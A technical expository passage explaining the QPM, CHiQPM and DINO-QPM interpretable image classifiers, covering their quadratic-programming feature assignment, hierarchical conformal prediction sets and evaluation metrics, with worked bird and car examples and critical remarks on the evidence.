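Q-SENN's classes are hard to compare because they have negative weights, biases and different numbers of features. QPM (Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model), which Norrenbrock and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, has none of these. Every class has exactly five of 50 shared features, and its logit is the sum of those five. Discrete optimisation, which searches for the best combination of yes-or-no decisions, selects the 50 features and assigns each class its five in one step. Fine-tuning then adapts the backbone to the fixed layer, as in the SLDD-Model.

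### Five features out of fifty

If *S* is a class's set of five features, its logit is

*y = Σ f_d, summed over the features d in S*

Suppose the cardinal's set is "red belly, crest, black face, thick bill, long tail", with activations of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 on a photograph. The logit is their sum, 6.5. Every weight is one or zero, so the five names fully describe the class's row in the decision layer. The layer also works without biases, because every class sums the same number of features and none gains an advantage from extra terms.

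The number of ways to choose five features from 50 is

*50! / (5! × 45!) = 2,118,760*

The 200 bird species use about one in 10,600 of these sets. Ten features would provide 252 sets, enough for every species to have its own, but each feature would have to describe 100 species on average, and few visible properties are common to half of all birds and absent from the other half. With 50 features, each describes 20 species on average. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the average rises to 100 classes per feature. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock and colleagues doubt that a person could find one property equally important to so many classes.

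To test whether giving every class the same number of features matters, the researchers trained a version in which classes had five features on average rather than exactly five each, with a bias to compensate classes that had fewer. It classified 84.3 per cent of the birds correctly, compared with 85.1 per cent for QPM. On the cars the figures were 91.6 and 91.8 per cent, too close to count as a difference. Requiring the same number of features for every class therefore does not seem to reduce accuracy.

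### The quadratic problem

The optimisation starts from a dense network trained with the diversity loss. It has two kinds of variables, all of which are either one or zero. The variable *s_d* is one if the new layer uses feature *d*, and *w_cd* is one if class *c* has feature *d*. With 2,048 features and 200 species, this makes 411,648 variables. The solver looks for the values that maximise

*Z = Z_A + Z_R + Z_B*

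*Z_A* rewards giving a class the features that go with it:

*Z_A = Σ_c Σ_d a_cd w_cd s_d*

Here *a_cd* is the correlation, across all training images, between the activation of feature *d* and a label that is one for images of class *c* and zero for all others. For the cardinal class, for example, it is high if the feature is usually stronger on cardinals than on other birds. An assignment counts only if the layer also uses the feature, so the formula multiplies two variables, *w_cd* and *s_d*, which makes the problem quadratic.

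*Z_R* penalises redundant features:

*Z_R = −Σ_d Σ_d' r_dd' s_d s_d'*

The number *r_dd'* measures how similar two features are in their correlations with all the classes. The researchers set all but the highest similarities to zero, choosing the threshold so that 50 features can be selected without any penalised pair. The diversity loss does not penalise two features for red feathers if one responds on the belly and the other on the back, but *Z_R* penalises selecting both if they correlate with the same species.

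*Z_B* adds a preference for individual features:

*Z_B = Σ_d b_d s_d*

In the standard version, *b_d* is high if the feature responds to a small part of the image when it is active.

The solution must also satisfy three constraints:

*Σ_d s_d = 50*

*Σ_d w_cd s_d = 5 for every class c*

*Σ_d w_cd w_c'd s_d < 5 for every two different classes c and c'*

The constraints fix the total number of features and the number per class, and prevent two classes from having the same five features. Without biases, classes with identical feature sets would always have identical logits.

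With only *Z_A*, the finished model classified 84.6 per cent of the birds correctly. Adding *Z_R* raised this to 85.0 per cent and reduced the average similarity between a feature and its closest counterpart from 33.9 to 22.7 per cent. Adding *Z_B* as well raised accuracy to 85.1 per cent and diversity by about a point. The gains in accuracy are hardly larger than the variation between training runs, but the drop in similarity is clear.

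### An example with four features and two classes

In this invented example, the solver must select three of four features and assign two of them to each of two species, the cardinal and the summer tanager. The correlations come from a dataset with many other birds, so a feature can correlate positively with both species.

| | Red belly | Red back | Crest | Pale bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with "cardinal" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
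| Correlation with "tanager" | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Preference for small regions | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

"Red belly" and "red back" are associated with the same species, so choosing both incurs a penalty of 0.2. The table shows the best permitted assignment for each of the four possible selections.

| Selection | Cardinal | Tanager | Z_A | Z_R | Z_B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
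| Belly, back, crest | Belly, crest | Belly, back | 2.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| Belly, crest, bill | Belly, crest | Belly, bill | 2.3 | 0 | +0.1 | **2.4** |
| Back, crest, bill | Back, crest | Back, bill | 2.1 | 0 | +0.1 | 2.2 |
| Belly, back, bill | Belly, back | Belly, bill | 2.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1.8 |

The selection with both red features has the highest correlation, but the redundancy penalty makes "belly, crest, bill" the best choice. This selection describes the two species by one shared feature and one distinguishing feature each. In the last row, "belly, back" would be the best set for both species, but two classes can't have identical sets. The tanager is assigned the bill because changing its set lowers the score less than changing the other species' set.

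### Finding a solution

Trying every selection is easy in the example, but there are about 10^101 ways to choose 50 features from 2,048. Once the features are selected, assigning them is simple because, apart from avoiding duplicates, each class takes the five that correlate with it most.

Norrenbrock and colleagues use Gurobi, a commercial solver. They add the constraints in stages, since the birds alone have 19,900 pairs of species that could end up with the same set of features. Gurobi first solves an easier problem, in which classes need only average five features. The researchers then add constraints for the classes with too few features and run the solver again, starting from a good solution for the features it has already selected. Once every class has five features, they handle classes with identical sets in the same way. The added constraints cover only features that have appeared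 so far, which keeps the problem small.

This usually takes less than four hours for the birds or the cars and about 11 hours for ImageNet. The number of photographs doesn't affect the solving time, because the correlations already summarise them. In the researchers' comparison, the steps after dense training on ImageNet took about 71 hours for QPM and about 120 each for Q-SENN and the SLDD-Model. On the birds, QPM was the slowest, taking roughly five hours compared with four for Q-SENN and two for the SLDD-Model. The solving time rises steeply with the number of selected features, exponentially according to *CHiQPM*, so selecting many more would be impractical.

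The solution that the researchers call optimal is optimal only for the simplified problem. To measure the effect of the simplification, they ran the solver on the full problem five times, allowing three days and 250 gigabytes of memory for each run. The objective was on average only 0.5 per cent higher than with the simplified problem, and the resulting models were 0.1 points less accurate. The runs did not rule out a solution about 3.7 per cent better than the simplified problem's, but finding it might not improve the model, because the correlations only approximate what will work after fine-tuning.

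Optimising all the choices together helps most when there are few features. With 20 features in total, the gain in accuracy over the earlier models reached 1.5 points.

### Comparing two classes

Two classes that share four features differ in only one feature each. In a QPM trained on ImageNet, the Rottweiler and the Doberman are such a pair. Each breed has its own head feature, and the other four features are the same. Subtracting one logit from the other removes everything they share:

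*y_Rottweiler − y_Doberman = f_Rottweiler head − f_Doberman head*

Only the two head features can therefore determine which breed gets the higher logit. This is a contrastive explanation, which explains why the network predicted one class rather than another, and it holds for every photograph. A dense layer cannot be explained as briefly, because all 2,048 features can affect the difference between two classes' logits.

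The formula also predicts that the network may confuse the two breeds when the dog's head is hidden, because both head features should then be weak and little else separates the breeds. Norrenbrock and colleagues show several photographs in which this happens because the head is hidden or at an awkward angle. The black and tan coonhound, a third breed with similar colouring, has both head features in its set, and the network confuses it with the other two when the photograph shows mainly a head.

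These examples are consistent with the explanation, but they are weak evidence that the features respond to heads. People and dense networks might also confuse the breeds without seeing the head. The paper does not report how many of the errors the explanations would have predicted. A stronger test would cover the head in some photographs and an equally large part of the body in others, and compare how often the prediction changed.

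One breed can still score higher than the other when the head is hidden. After normalisation, an absent feature has a negative value that can differ between features. If it were −0.4 for the Rottweiler's head and −0.6 for the Doberman's, the Rottweiler would lead by 0.2 whenever neither head was visible. This difference acts like a small bias that readers cannot see from the list of five names. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge in *CHiQPM* that a feature's absence has an effect, and this later model sets negative values to zero.

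Among the birds, a QPM separates the Bronzed Cowbird from the very similar Shiny Cowbird by a feature that appears to respond to the former's red eye. In photographs of these two species, the feature was stronger by almost four times its mean when the label included a red eye. However, any feature that distinguished the species would pass this test, because their eye colours differ. The network's failure to recognise Bronzed Cowbirds in photographs without a visible red eye is better evidence. The name "red eye" fits less well across all 200 species, where the feature is a much poorer guide to eye colour because it also responds to other things.

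According to *CHiQPM*, such pairs make up only 0.13 per cent of all pairs of bird species, or about 26 out of 19,900. Giving each species five features at random would produce about two, so the optimisation does bring similar classes together, but at least three quarters of the species have no partner that differs in only one feature. By default, the code that Norrenbrock and colleagues published compares only classes that share four features. It also picks example photographs that the network classified correctly and in which the features are strong and respond to different regions. The resulting pictures therefore show QPM's explanations at their clearest. CHiQPM later added a constraint to make pairs that differ in one feature more common.

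### Similar birds and similar descriptions

A contrastive explanation is most useful if the classes that look alike to people also have similar descriptions. Structural grounding, the measure on which Q-SENN scored below the dense network, tests this on the 25 pairs of bird species most alike in their attribute labels:

*structural grounding = Σ (similarity of the weights) / Σ (similarity of the attributes)*

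In QPM, the similarity of two rows is the number of shared features divided by five. Two sets chosen at random would share half a feature on average, a similarity of 10 per cent. The maximum is 80 per cent, because no two classes may share all five features. QPM scores 47.9 per cent, about twice Q-SENN's score. The attribute similarities of the 25 pairs are close to one (0.97 for the two cowbirds), so this score means that the pairs share a little over two features on average. That is far more than chance, but a typical pair of near-identical birds still differs in two or three features.

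The improvement probably comes from how QPM chooses features. glm-saga, which fits the layers of the two earlier models, optimises weights to separate the classes, and this can give similar species different features. QPM's objective gives each species the features that correlate with it, and similar birds tend to correlate with the same ones. The constraints require only one feature to differ between them.

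QPM also outperforms the two earlier models with other backbones, but it does not always beat the dense network. With ResNet-34, a smaller version of ResNet-50, QPM scores 39.0 per cent and the dense network 39.6.

### Where QPM does better and worse

The same paper also measures each feature's contrastiveness, which is how clearly the feature is either on or off. Despite the name, it does not involve comparing classes. The researchers fit two bell curves to the feature's values on all images and subtract the overlap of the curves from one. A feature with two well-separated groups of values scores close to 100 per cent.

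Class-independence is the average share of a feature's activation that does not come from its strongest class. Class detectors, such as PIP-Net's, therefore lower it. Diversity is the scale-corrected version of diversity@5, which measures whether a class's five features respond in different places.

QPM and the SLDD-Model started from the same dense networks and used the same fine-tuning settings, so the differences between them come from the choice and assignment of features. All values are percentages for ResNet-50.

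| | SLDD-Model | Q-SENN | QPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural grounding, birds | 29.2 | 23.4 | **47.9** |
| Structural grounding, ImageNet | **36.9** | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| Contrastiveness, birds | 87.2 | 93.0 | **96.0** |
| Contrastiveness, ImageNet | **93.4** | 92.6 | 89.3 |
| Class-independence, birds | 96.2 | 95.5 | **97.0** |
| Class-independence, ImageNet | 98.6 | 98.7 | **99.1** |
| Diversity, birds | 88.2 | **93.3** | 90.1 |
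| Diversity, ImageNet | 64.7 | **82.0** | 64.1 |

On the birds, QPM leads on every measure except diversity, and the results on the cars are similar. On ImageNet it leads only in class-independence, and the features of a class overlap much more than in Q-SENN.

The small lead in class-independence means little. A feature that responded equally to 20 species and to nothing else would score 95 per cent, because each species would supply a twentieth of its activation. (*CHiQPM* gives 90 per cent for this case, which does not follow from its formula.) All three models score above 95 per cent on the birds, and above this level a higher score may reflect only weak responses to unrelated birds.

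Structural grounding is also less reliable on ImageNet than on the bird dataset. It relies on CLIP's similarity scores for class names, which are doubtful, partly because a name like "crane" can refer to both a bird and a machine. The comparison also favours the SLDD-Model and Q-SENN, which give some pairs of classes identical or nearly identical weights. Such pairs raise the score but make the explanations less useful to a reader. QPM limits the similarity between classes to 80 per cent. These problems with the metric do not explain the lower contrastiveness and diversity on ImageNet.

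None of these measures shows whether a single feature matches a property that people would name. On the alignment measure from *Q-SENN*, QPM scores 1.9 on the birds, the same as the SLDD-Model did in that earlier study. QPM improves on earlier models in how its classes relate to one another, but a reader still has to work out what each feature responds to.

### Steering the choice of features

A developer can replace the preference *b_d*, which rewards small regions, with any number that describes how desirable a feature is, without changing the rest of the optimisation problem. This lets developers fix problems in the class descriptions before deployment, an aim the researchers set out in *Making AI Image Recognition Transparent*, a summary for their research centre, L3S.

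Norrenbrock and colleagues tried this on TravelingBirds, the dataset with misleading backgrounds. They assumed that a developer had noticed features responding to the background and wanted features that respond nearer the centre of the image, where the bird usually is. For each photograph, they measured the distance from the strongest point of a feature map to the nearest edge, and set the penalty to

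*1 / (1 + distance)*

A feature that peaks at the edge of a photograph receives a penalty of 1, and one that peaks three grid cells further in receives 0.25. The feature's overall penalty is the average over the photographs, weighted by activation. This preference also has 100 times the usual weight.

Accuracy on TravelingBirds rose from 64.7 to 68.9 per cent, slightly above Q-SENN's 67.0. On the ordinary bird photographs it fell from 82.9 to 82.4 per cent. These models were given photographs that had not been cropped to the bird. The developer only had to solve the optimisation problem again and repeat the fine-tuning, without adding labels or retraining the dense network.

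The experiment shows that the adjustment works once someone knows what is wrong. It does not test whether people would discover the problem from the class descriptions, since the researchers knew from the start that the backgrounds were misleading. The adjustment also relies on birds being near the centre of the photo, and would not help against a misleading object next to the bird.

QPM needs a dataset with many classes that have visible properties in common, so that the classes can share features. The researchers see medicine and self-driving cars as the most valuable uses, but knew of no suitable public dataset from either field. They have not tested the explanations on people, and *CHiQPM* lists human studies as future work. It is therefore unknown whether someone who reads that two breeds differ only in the head can predict the network's mistakes better than someone who only looks at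 the dogs.

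## CHiQPM: explanations arranged as a hierarchy, with calibrated sets of answers

QPM can explain the difference between two classes in a few words when they share four of their five features, but such pairs are rare. It also gives a single answer even when the photograph does not show the feature that distinguishes the classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues addressed both problems in CHiQPM (Calibrated Hierarchical QPM), presented at NeurIPS in 2025. CHiQPM still assigns each class five of 50 features, all with a weight of one. It makes more pairs of similar classes differ in a single feature, and it can answer with a set of classes when the evidence is not enough to choose one.

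### More pairs that differ in one feature

The change starts in the optimisation problem that QPM already solves. Norrenbrock and colleagues compare the classes by their correlations with the dense network's features and list the most similar pairs. A parameter, ρ, sets the length of the list as a multiple of the number of classes. The default of 0.5 gives 100 pairs for the 200 bird species, or one close partner per species on average. For every pair *c* and *c'* on the list, the solution must satisfy

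*Σ_d w_cd w_c'd s_d = 4*

whereas QPM only required this sum to be less than five. Some pairs on the list may fit badly, so after the first solution the researchers keep the 50 selected features and let the solver exchange pairs, as long as the total does not fall below 100. On ImageNet they leave the constraint out, because enough such pairs arise without it.

Structural grounding rises from 47.9 per cent in QPM to 75.0 per cent in CHiQPM, close to the maximum of about 80. The pairs of similar birds used in this measure come from human attribute labels, which the constraint never uses, so the species that the network treats as similar are largely those that people consider similar. The result is weaker with Inception-v3, at 52.8 per cent.

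A longer list can lower accuracy, which begins to fall at ρ = 0.7. Norrenbrock and colleagues suspect that some species then have to share features for properties they do not have in common. The constraint also makes the features change more during fine-tuning. The average correlation between a feature before and after is 0.78, compared with 0.86 in QPM.

### Narrowing down the candidates

After normalising the features, CHiQPM replaces every negative value with zero, so an absent feature adds nothing to any class. It then sorts each class's five features by their activation on the photograph, strongest first, and compares this order with the predicted class's order. At level 1, the candidates are all the classes with the same strongest feature as the predicted class. At level 2, the two strongest features must match in the same order. Each further level adds one more feature, until only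 the predicted class remains at level 5.

The paper's main example is a model with three features per class. Like QPM, it distinguishes the Bronzed Cowbird from the Shiny Cowbird only by the red-eye feature. In one test photograph of a Bronzed Cowbird, the eye is pale and hard to see. The activations and some of the feature names in this table are invented.

| Species | Strongest feature | Second | Third | Logit |
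|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronzed Cowbird | Neck 2.0 | Dark plumage 1.6 | Red eye 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Shiny Cowbird | Neck 2.0 | Dark plumage 1.6 | Glossy back 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Red-winged Blackbird | Neck 2.0 | Dark plumage 1.6 | Red wing 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Common Raven | Neck 2.0 | Heavy bill 0.4 | Long tail 0.1 | 2.5 |

All four species match at level 1. The raven no longer matches at level 2, and only the Bronzed Cowbird still matches at level 3. But its lead depends on an activation of 0.3, so it is safer to stop at level 2 and answer "one of these three black birds". In the real example, five species match at level 2, and CHiQPM returns a set of black birds that includes the correct one. For another photograph, in which the red eye is visible, it returns only the Bronzed Cowbird.

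The order of the features depends on the photograph. If the red eye had an activation of 1.8, it would move up to second place for the Bronzed Cowbird, and the other species would drop out at level 2. To test whether this flexibility matters, Norrenbrock and colleagues compared the photograph-dependent order with a fixed order for each class, based on average activations in the training images. The table shows how often the set contained the correct species at each level, and the set's average size.

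| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order from the photograph: correct (%) | 96.5 | 93.8 | 91.6 | 89.5 | 85.3 |
| Order from the photograph: set size | 20.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Fixed order: correct (%) | 89.7 | 87.4 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Fixed order: set size | 18.5 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

With the flexible order, sets of about two species contain the right one 91.6 per cent of the time. The fixed order does not reach that figure even with sets of 18 species. The researchers attribute this to distinctive features such as the red eye, which are strong on average and therefore come early in a fixed order, where they rule out similar species too soon.

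The hierarchy can also show which cues a model does not use. A CHiQPM trained on Stanford Cars separates a convertible from the matching coupé by two features that respond around the windows. For a photograph of the convertible with its roof up, both features were weak and the model returned both cars. A person would have looked at the fabric roof, which the model evidently does not use. The paper does not report how often a hidden feature leads to a sensible set in this way, so these pictures illustrate the method but do not test it.

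### Conformal prediction

The hierarchy provides up to five sets for each photograph but no rule for choosing between them. CHiQPM chooses using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a classifier's scores into sets with a guaranteed maximum error rate, α. The user chooses α. The proportion of sets that contain the correct class is called the coverage. If α is 10 per cent, the coverage must be at least 90 per cent.

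The method needs calibration data, which are labelled images that played no part in training. It also needs a nonconformity score, a number that is high when a class fits an image badly. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the network gives the class. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, which works as follows:

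1. Compute the score of the correct class for each of the *n* calibration images.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new image, return every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose there are nine calibration images with scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90, and α is 20 per cent. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.60, and a set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.40. If the network gives the Bronzed Cowbird a probability of 0.45 and the Shiny Cowbird 0.42, it returns both.

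With the score of the new image's correct class, the nine calibration scores become ten. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order. The set contains the correct class whenever that score takes one of the first eight places, which guarantees a probability of 80 per cent that the correct class is in the set.

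This argument requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent random draws from one collection meet this condition. Calibrating on summer photographs and using the model in winter would violate it, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

The argument holds even if the network is poor and the score is meaningless. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that random scores would still give the promised coverage, but the sets would be large and useless. Correct coverage is therefore no evidence that CHiQPM's features mean anything. Set size is more informative, and Norrenbrock and colleagues use it in *MonoQPM* to evaluate a later model.

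The guarantee also holds only on average. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, the sets reach the promised 90 per cent coverage by always containing the correct answer for a group that makes up 90 per cent of people and never containing it for the other 10 per cent. Guaranteeing coverage for each input is impossible without strong assumptions about the data.

Norrenbrock and colleagues compare CHiQPM with two standard methods that have different aims. One of them, THR (short for "threshold"), uses the simple score from the example. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman proved in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) that a single threshold on the probabilities gives the smallest sets on average if the probabilities are correct.

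But Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) object in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* that using the same threshold for easy and hard images often leaves the hard ones below their target coverage. Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets (APS), scores each class by adding its probability to those of all the more likely classes. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 therefore give scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. An image whose probability is spread over many classes needs a large set to reach the threshold, which improves coverage for hard images but makes the average set larger.

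### CHiQPM's score

CHiQPM uses the same procedure with a score based on the hierarchy. The formulas here follow the corrected version of the paper, because those in the conference proceedings did not match the researchers' code.

Let δ_j be one if a class has the same *j* strongest features as the predicted class, in the same order, and zero otherwise. Let *f_j* be the activation of the class's *j*-th strongest feature. The simplest score adds up the activations along the shared path:

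*s_up = −Σ_j δ_j f_j, for j from 1 to 5*

The minus sign makes a class with strong shared features conform well. This score cannot separate the Shiny Cowbird from the Red-winged Blackbird in the example, since both leave the path at the same point. A second version therefore also counts *f_div*, the first feature on which a class differs from the predicted one:

*s_sel = −f_div − Σ_j δ_j f_j, for j from 1 to 4*

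(For the predicted class itself, *f_div* is its weakest feature.) The final score limits how far up the hierarchy a set can reach. On the calibration images, Norrenbrock and colleagues find the highest level at which the sets still contain the correct class often enough, and call it *n_limit*. The score becomes

*s = δ_n_limit × (−f_div − Σ_j δ_j f_j), for j from n_limit + 1 to 4*

A class that branches off the path before this level gets a score of zero, the worst possible. The scores of the remaining classes exclude the features up to the limit, because all of these classes share them.

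With three features per class the sums stop at 2 instead of 4 (and at 3 for *s_up*). If the limit is level 2, the four species in the earlier example have these scores:

| Species | s_up | s_sel | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronzed Cowbird | −3.9 | −3.9 | −0.3 |
| Shiny Cowbird | −3.6 | −3.8 | −0.2 |
| Red-winged Blackbird | −3.6 | −3.7 | −0.1 |
| Common Raven | −2.0 | −2.4 | 0 |

A threshold of −0.05 would return the first three species, and a threshold of −0.15 would return only the two cowbirds. The hierarchy shows why each species is in the set and which feature would have had to be stronger to give a smaller set.

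Norrenbrock and colleagues state that CHiQPM keeps all the guarantees of conformal prediction because it changes only the score. However, the proof requires a score that does not depend on the calibration images, and CHiQPM uses those images to choose *n_limit*. The effect should be small because there are only five levels to choose from, and the measured coverage was at or very close to the target in every test. A strict guarantee would need separate images for choosing the level.

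### The price of coherent sets

For calibration, the researchers set aside the first ten test photographs of each class, which comes to 2,000 for the bird dataset CUB-2011. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 calibration examples enough for most purposes. The table gives the average number of species per set on CUB-2011. All the methods use the same trained CHiQPM.

| Method | 12% error | 10% error | 7.5% error | 5% error |
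|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHiQPM, final score | 1.22 | 1.73 | 2.94 | 9.05 |
| CHiQPM, s_sel | 4.62 | 6.15 | 9.53 | 29.4 |
| CHiQPM, s_up | 3.03 | 3.91 | 8.87 | 18.7 |
| THR | 1.16 | 1.32 | 1.67 | 2.41 |
| APS | 6.30 | 7.20 | 8.54 | 11.3 |

When CHiQPM gives a single answer, it is wrong for 14.7 per cent of the birds, so reducing the error rate to 12 per cent requires only a few sets with more than one species. At that rate, its hierarchical sets are only slightly larger than THR's, averaging 1.22 species against 1.16. At an error rate of 5 per cent, they average 9.05 species, nearly four times as many as THR's.

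The jump occurs because sets fixed at level 2 contain the right species 93.8 per cent of the time, which is enough for an error rate of 7.5 per cent but not for 5 per cent. CHiQPM then has to go up to level 1, where about 20 species share the strongest feature. THR can add a single likely species from anywhere in the hierarchy, while CHiQPM has to include a much larger branch. The sets are even larger with some other backbones, averaging 26.8 species with ResNet-34 and 61.5 with Inception-v3 at 5 per cent error.

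Norrenbrock and colleagues call these set sizes competitive. That is fair at the higher error rates, but at 5 per cent the sets are competitive only with those of APS, which produces larger sets for a different purpose, to maintain coverage on hard images. Limiting the level could make coverage less equal, since some species have few close relatives in the hierarchy, but the researchers report no such effect on the measures they checked.

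CHiQPM's sets are larger, but the species in them are more similar to each other. Norrenbrock and colleagues measure this as set coherence, the average similarity in human attribute labels between species that appear in a set together. CHiQPM's own sets are the most coherent at every size they compared. THR also gives much more coherent sets on CHiQPM than on other models, so part of the benefit comes from the class descriptions and doesn't require the hierarchical score. The constraint on similar pairs also makes the sets smaller. At 7.5 per cent error, sets have 2.9 species with ρ at 0.5 and 6.3 with ρ at 0.1.

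Whether a set of nine related birds is more useful than a set of two or three less similar ones depends on the person choosing. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) provides evidence that people can make good use of such sets. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a set does not indicate how credible each member is, so users need their own strategy for choosing between them. CHiQPM's hierarchy at least shows an expert which feature to look for next.

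The best support for coherent sets comes from a different method, described in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025). Its sets follow a hierarchy of classes that people supplied in advance, and annotators significantly preferred them to ordinary sets. That preference may not carry over to CHiQPM, because CHiQPM builds its hierarchy from learned features, which may be harder to understand.

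### The feature grounding loss

Making similar classes share four features creates a problem in fine-tuning. The usual classification loss changes each feature in proportion to its gradient, which here equals the total probability of all the classes that have the feature, minus one if the correct class is among them. Suppose the correct answer is the Bronzed Cowbird, and the network gives it a probability of 0.7, the Shiny Cowbird 0.299 and all other species 0.001. If no other species has these features, the gradient is

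*red eye: 0.7 − 1 = −0.3*

*each shared feature: 0.7 + 0.299 − 1 = −0.001*

Training therefore strengthens the red-eye feature 300 times as much as any of the shared ones. In the paper's example, which uses activations typical of the bird dataset, the ratio is about 4,000. This pushes the red-eye feature to respond to anything Bronzed Cowbirds have, such as their body shape, so it can stop responding specifically to red eyes, the one property that would make it a good explanation.

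The feature grounding loss spreads this pressure more evenly:

*L_feat = −(average activation of the correct class's features − average activation of all other features) / highest activation*

If the five features of the correct class average 1.0, the other 45 average 0.2 and the highest activation is 2.0, the loss is −0.4. Raising any of the five lowers the loss by the same amount, whether or not another species shares it, and so does suppressing features that belong to other classes. Dividing by the highest activation stops the network from lowering the loss by simply making every activation larger. (In the experiments the average of the other features counted double by mistake. Norrenbrock and colleagues repeated some of them with the correct formula and found a negligible difference.)

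They compared the loss with an L1 penalty, which simply discourages activations. Alignment is Q-SENN's score for how well features match human attribute labels, and the last column gives the average share of features that are nonzero on a test photograph.

| Fine-tuning on CUB-2011 | Accuracy (%) | Alignment | Active features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the grounding loss | 85.3 | 3.0 | 39.9 |
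| L1 penalty on all features | 85.3 | 3.4 | 31.3 |
| L1 penalty on the other classes' features | 85.1 | 3.6 | 26.4 |
| With the grounding loss | 85.3 | 3.8 | 22.3 |

The loss reduces the number of active features from about 20 of the 50 to 11 without lowering accuracy. A hierarchy with 11 features is small enough to draw in full.

The gain in alignment is less certain, because across the four rows alignment rises almost in a straight line as the share of active features falls, and the score is higher for rarely active features anyway. The improvement may therefore come from sparser activations in general rather than from the more even gradient that motivated the loss. Setting negative values to zero had a larger effect than the grounding loss. Alignment was 1.9 without either change, and setting negative values to zero raised it by 1.1 points, while adding the loss raised it by another 0.8.

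The loss also rewards a strong red-eye feature in every photograph labelled "Bronzed Cowbird", including those that do not show the eye. In principle, this could teach the feature to respond to something else, which is the fault the loss is meant to correct. The photograph with the pale eye suggests that this did not happen there, but it is a single example. A test on many photographs with and without a visible eye would show whether the feature responds to the eye itself.

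On ImageNet, the features of a class overlap more in CHiQPM than in QPM, with diversity falling from 64.1 to 42.9 per cent. Norrenbrock and colleagues attribute this to the grounding loss outweighing the diversity loss. Giving the diversity loss 12 times its usual weight raised diversity to 77.0 per cent and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. They also doubt that the ImageNet feature maps always show the region a feature responds to. One feature concentrated much of its activation on the same patch in different photographs, so a reader who tried to name it from its map would probably get it wrong.

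## DINO-QPM and ProtoQuant: interpretable layers on frozen pretrained models

The SLDD-Model, Q-SENN, QPM and CHiQPM all retrain the backbone so that its features fit the sparse layer. This is manageable with ResNet-50 but takes a lot of compute with much larger networks, because every training step runs the whole network forwards and backwards. Retraining also produces a separate copy of the network for each task, whereas many tasks can share one frozen model. If a company sells access to a model's outputs and keeps the weights private, nobody outside the company can retrain it.

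Wong and colleagues avoided retraining by freezing the backbone, but a decision layer fitted this way loses much of its accuracy when limited to five features per class. Two models from 2026 therefore add a trained component between the frozen backbone and the decision layer. DINO-QPM adds a small network that computes new features, and keeps QPM's binary weights. ProtoQuant learns a fixed vocabulary of image patterns and does not constrain the decision layer's weights.

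### How DINO-QPM turns patches into features

Robert Zimmermann and others in the Hannover group published *DINO-QPM* in April 2026. Its backbone is DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes an embedding, a list of numbers, for each patch. The version used here divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 16-by-16 grid and computes 768 numbers per patch. It also computes the CLS token, an embedding that summarises the whole image. The usual way to classify with DINOv2 is a linear probe, an ordinary dense decision layer trained on the CLS token.

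DINO-QPM ignores the CLS token. A four-layer network, the adapter, converts each patch's 768 numbers into 512 features, processing every patch separately and in the same way. Each feature therefore has a 16 by 16 map, and its activation is the map's average. Training then follows QPM, again with 50 features in total and five per class, but updates the adapter instead of the backbone. The dense stage takes 40 passes through the training images and fine-tuning takes another 50.

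Averaging keeps the features traceable because it is only a sum. If *S* is a class's set of five features and *F_d(p)* is the value of feature *d* at patch *p*, the logit is

*y = Σ_d (1/256) Σ_p F_d(p) = (1/256) Σ_p Σ_d F_d(p), for d in S*

The second form adds up the same numbers patch by patch. If a "beak" feature has a value of 25.6 at one patch, that patch adds exactly 0.1 to the logit of every class with the feature. A feature computed from the CLS token has no such map of patch contributions, because the backbone has already merged the patches irreversibly.

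During fine-tuning, two penalties discourage unnecessary activation. One is the average absolute value of the 50 activations, and the other is the average absolute value of all the entries in their maps. They differ only when a map has both positive and negative entries. For example, the values 4, 1, −1 and 0 average 1, but their absolute values average 1.5, so the map penalty also discourages responses that cancel out. It does not directly favour compact maps, because 4, 0, 0, 0 receives the same penalty as 1, 1, 1, 1. It penalises every response, and the classification loss preserves those that help to identify the bird. In the researchers' example of a finch, the penalty removes scattered responses in the background.

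### Accuracy and plausibility

To measure where the evidence lies, the researchers introduced plausibility. They add up the maps of the predicted class's features, multiplied by their weights, and calculate how much of the total falls on the bird:

*plausibility = Σ_p M(p)E(p) / Σ_p E(p)*

Here *E(p)* is the combined evidence at patch *p*, and *M(p)* is one if the patch is inside the bird's outline and zero otherwise. The outlines come from human annotators, and the researchers widen them by one patch on every side so that features on the bird's edge count as hits.

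All values in the table are percentages, and the photographs are not cropped to the bird.

| Model | Accuracy, birds | Accuracy, cars | Plausibility, birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, linear probe on the CLS token | 87.9 | 91.7 | 42.6 |
| DINOv2, dense layer on averaged patches | 78.1 | 92.9 | 32.7 |
| QPM with a retrained ResNet-50 | 82.9 | 92.1 | 82.9 |
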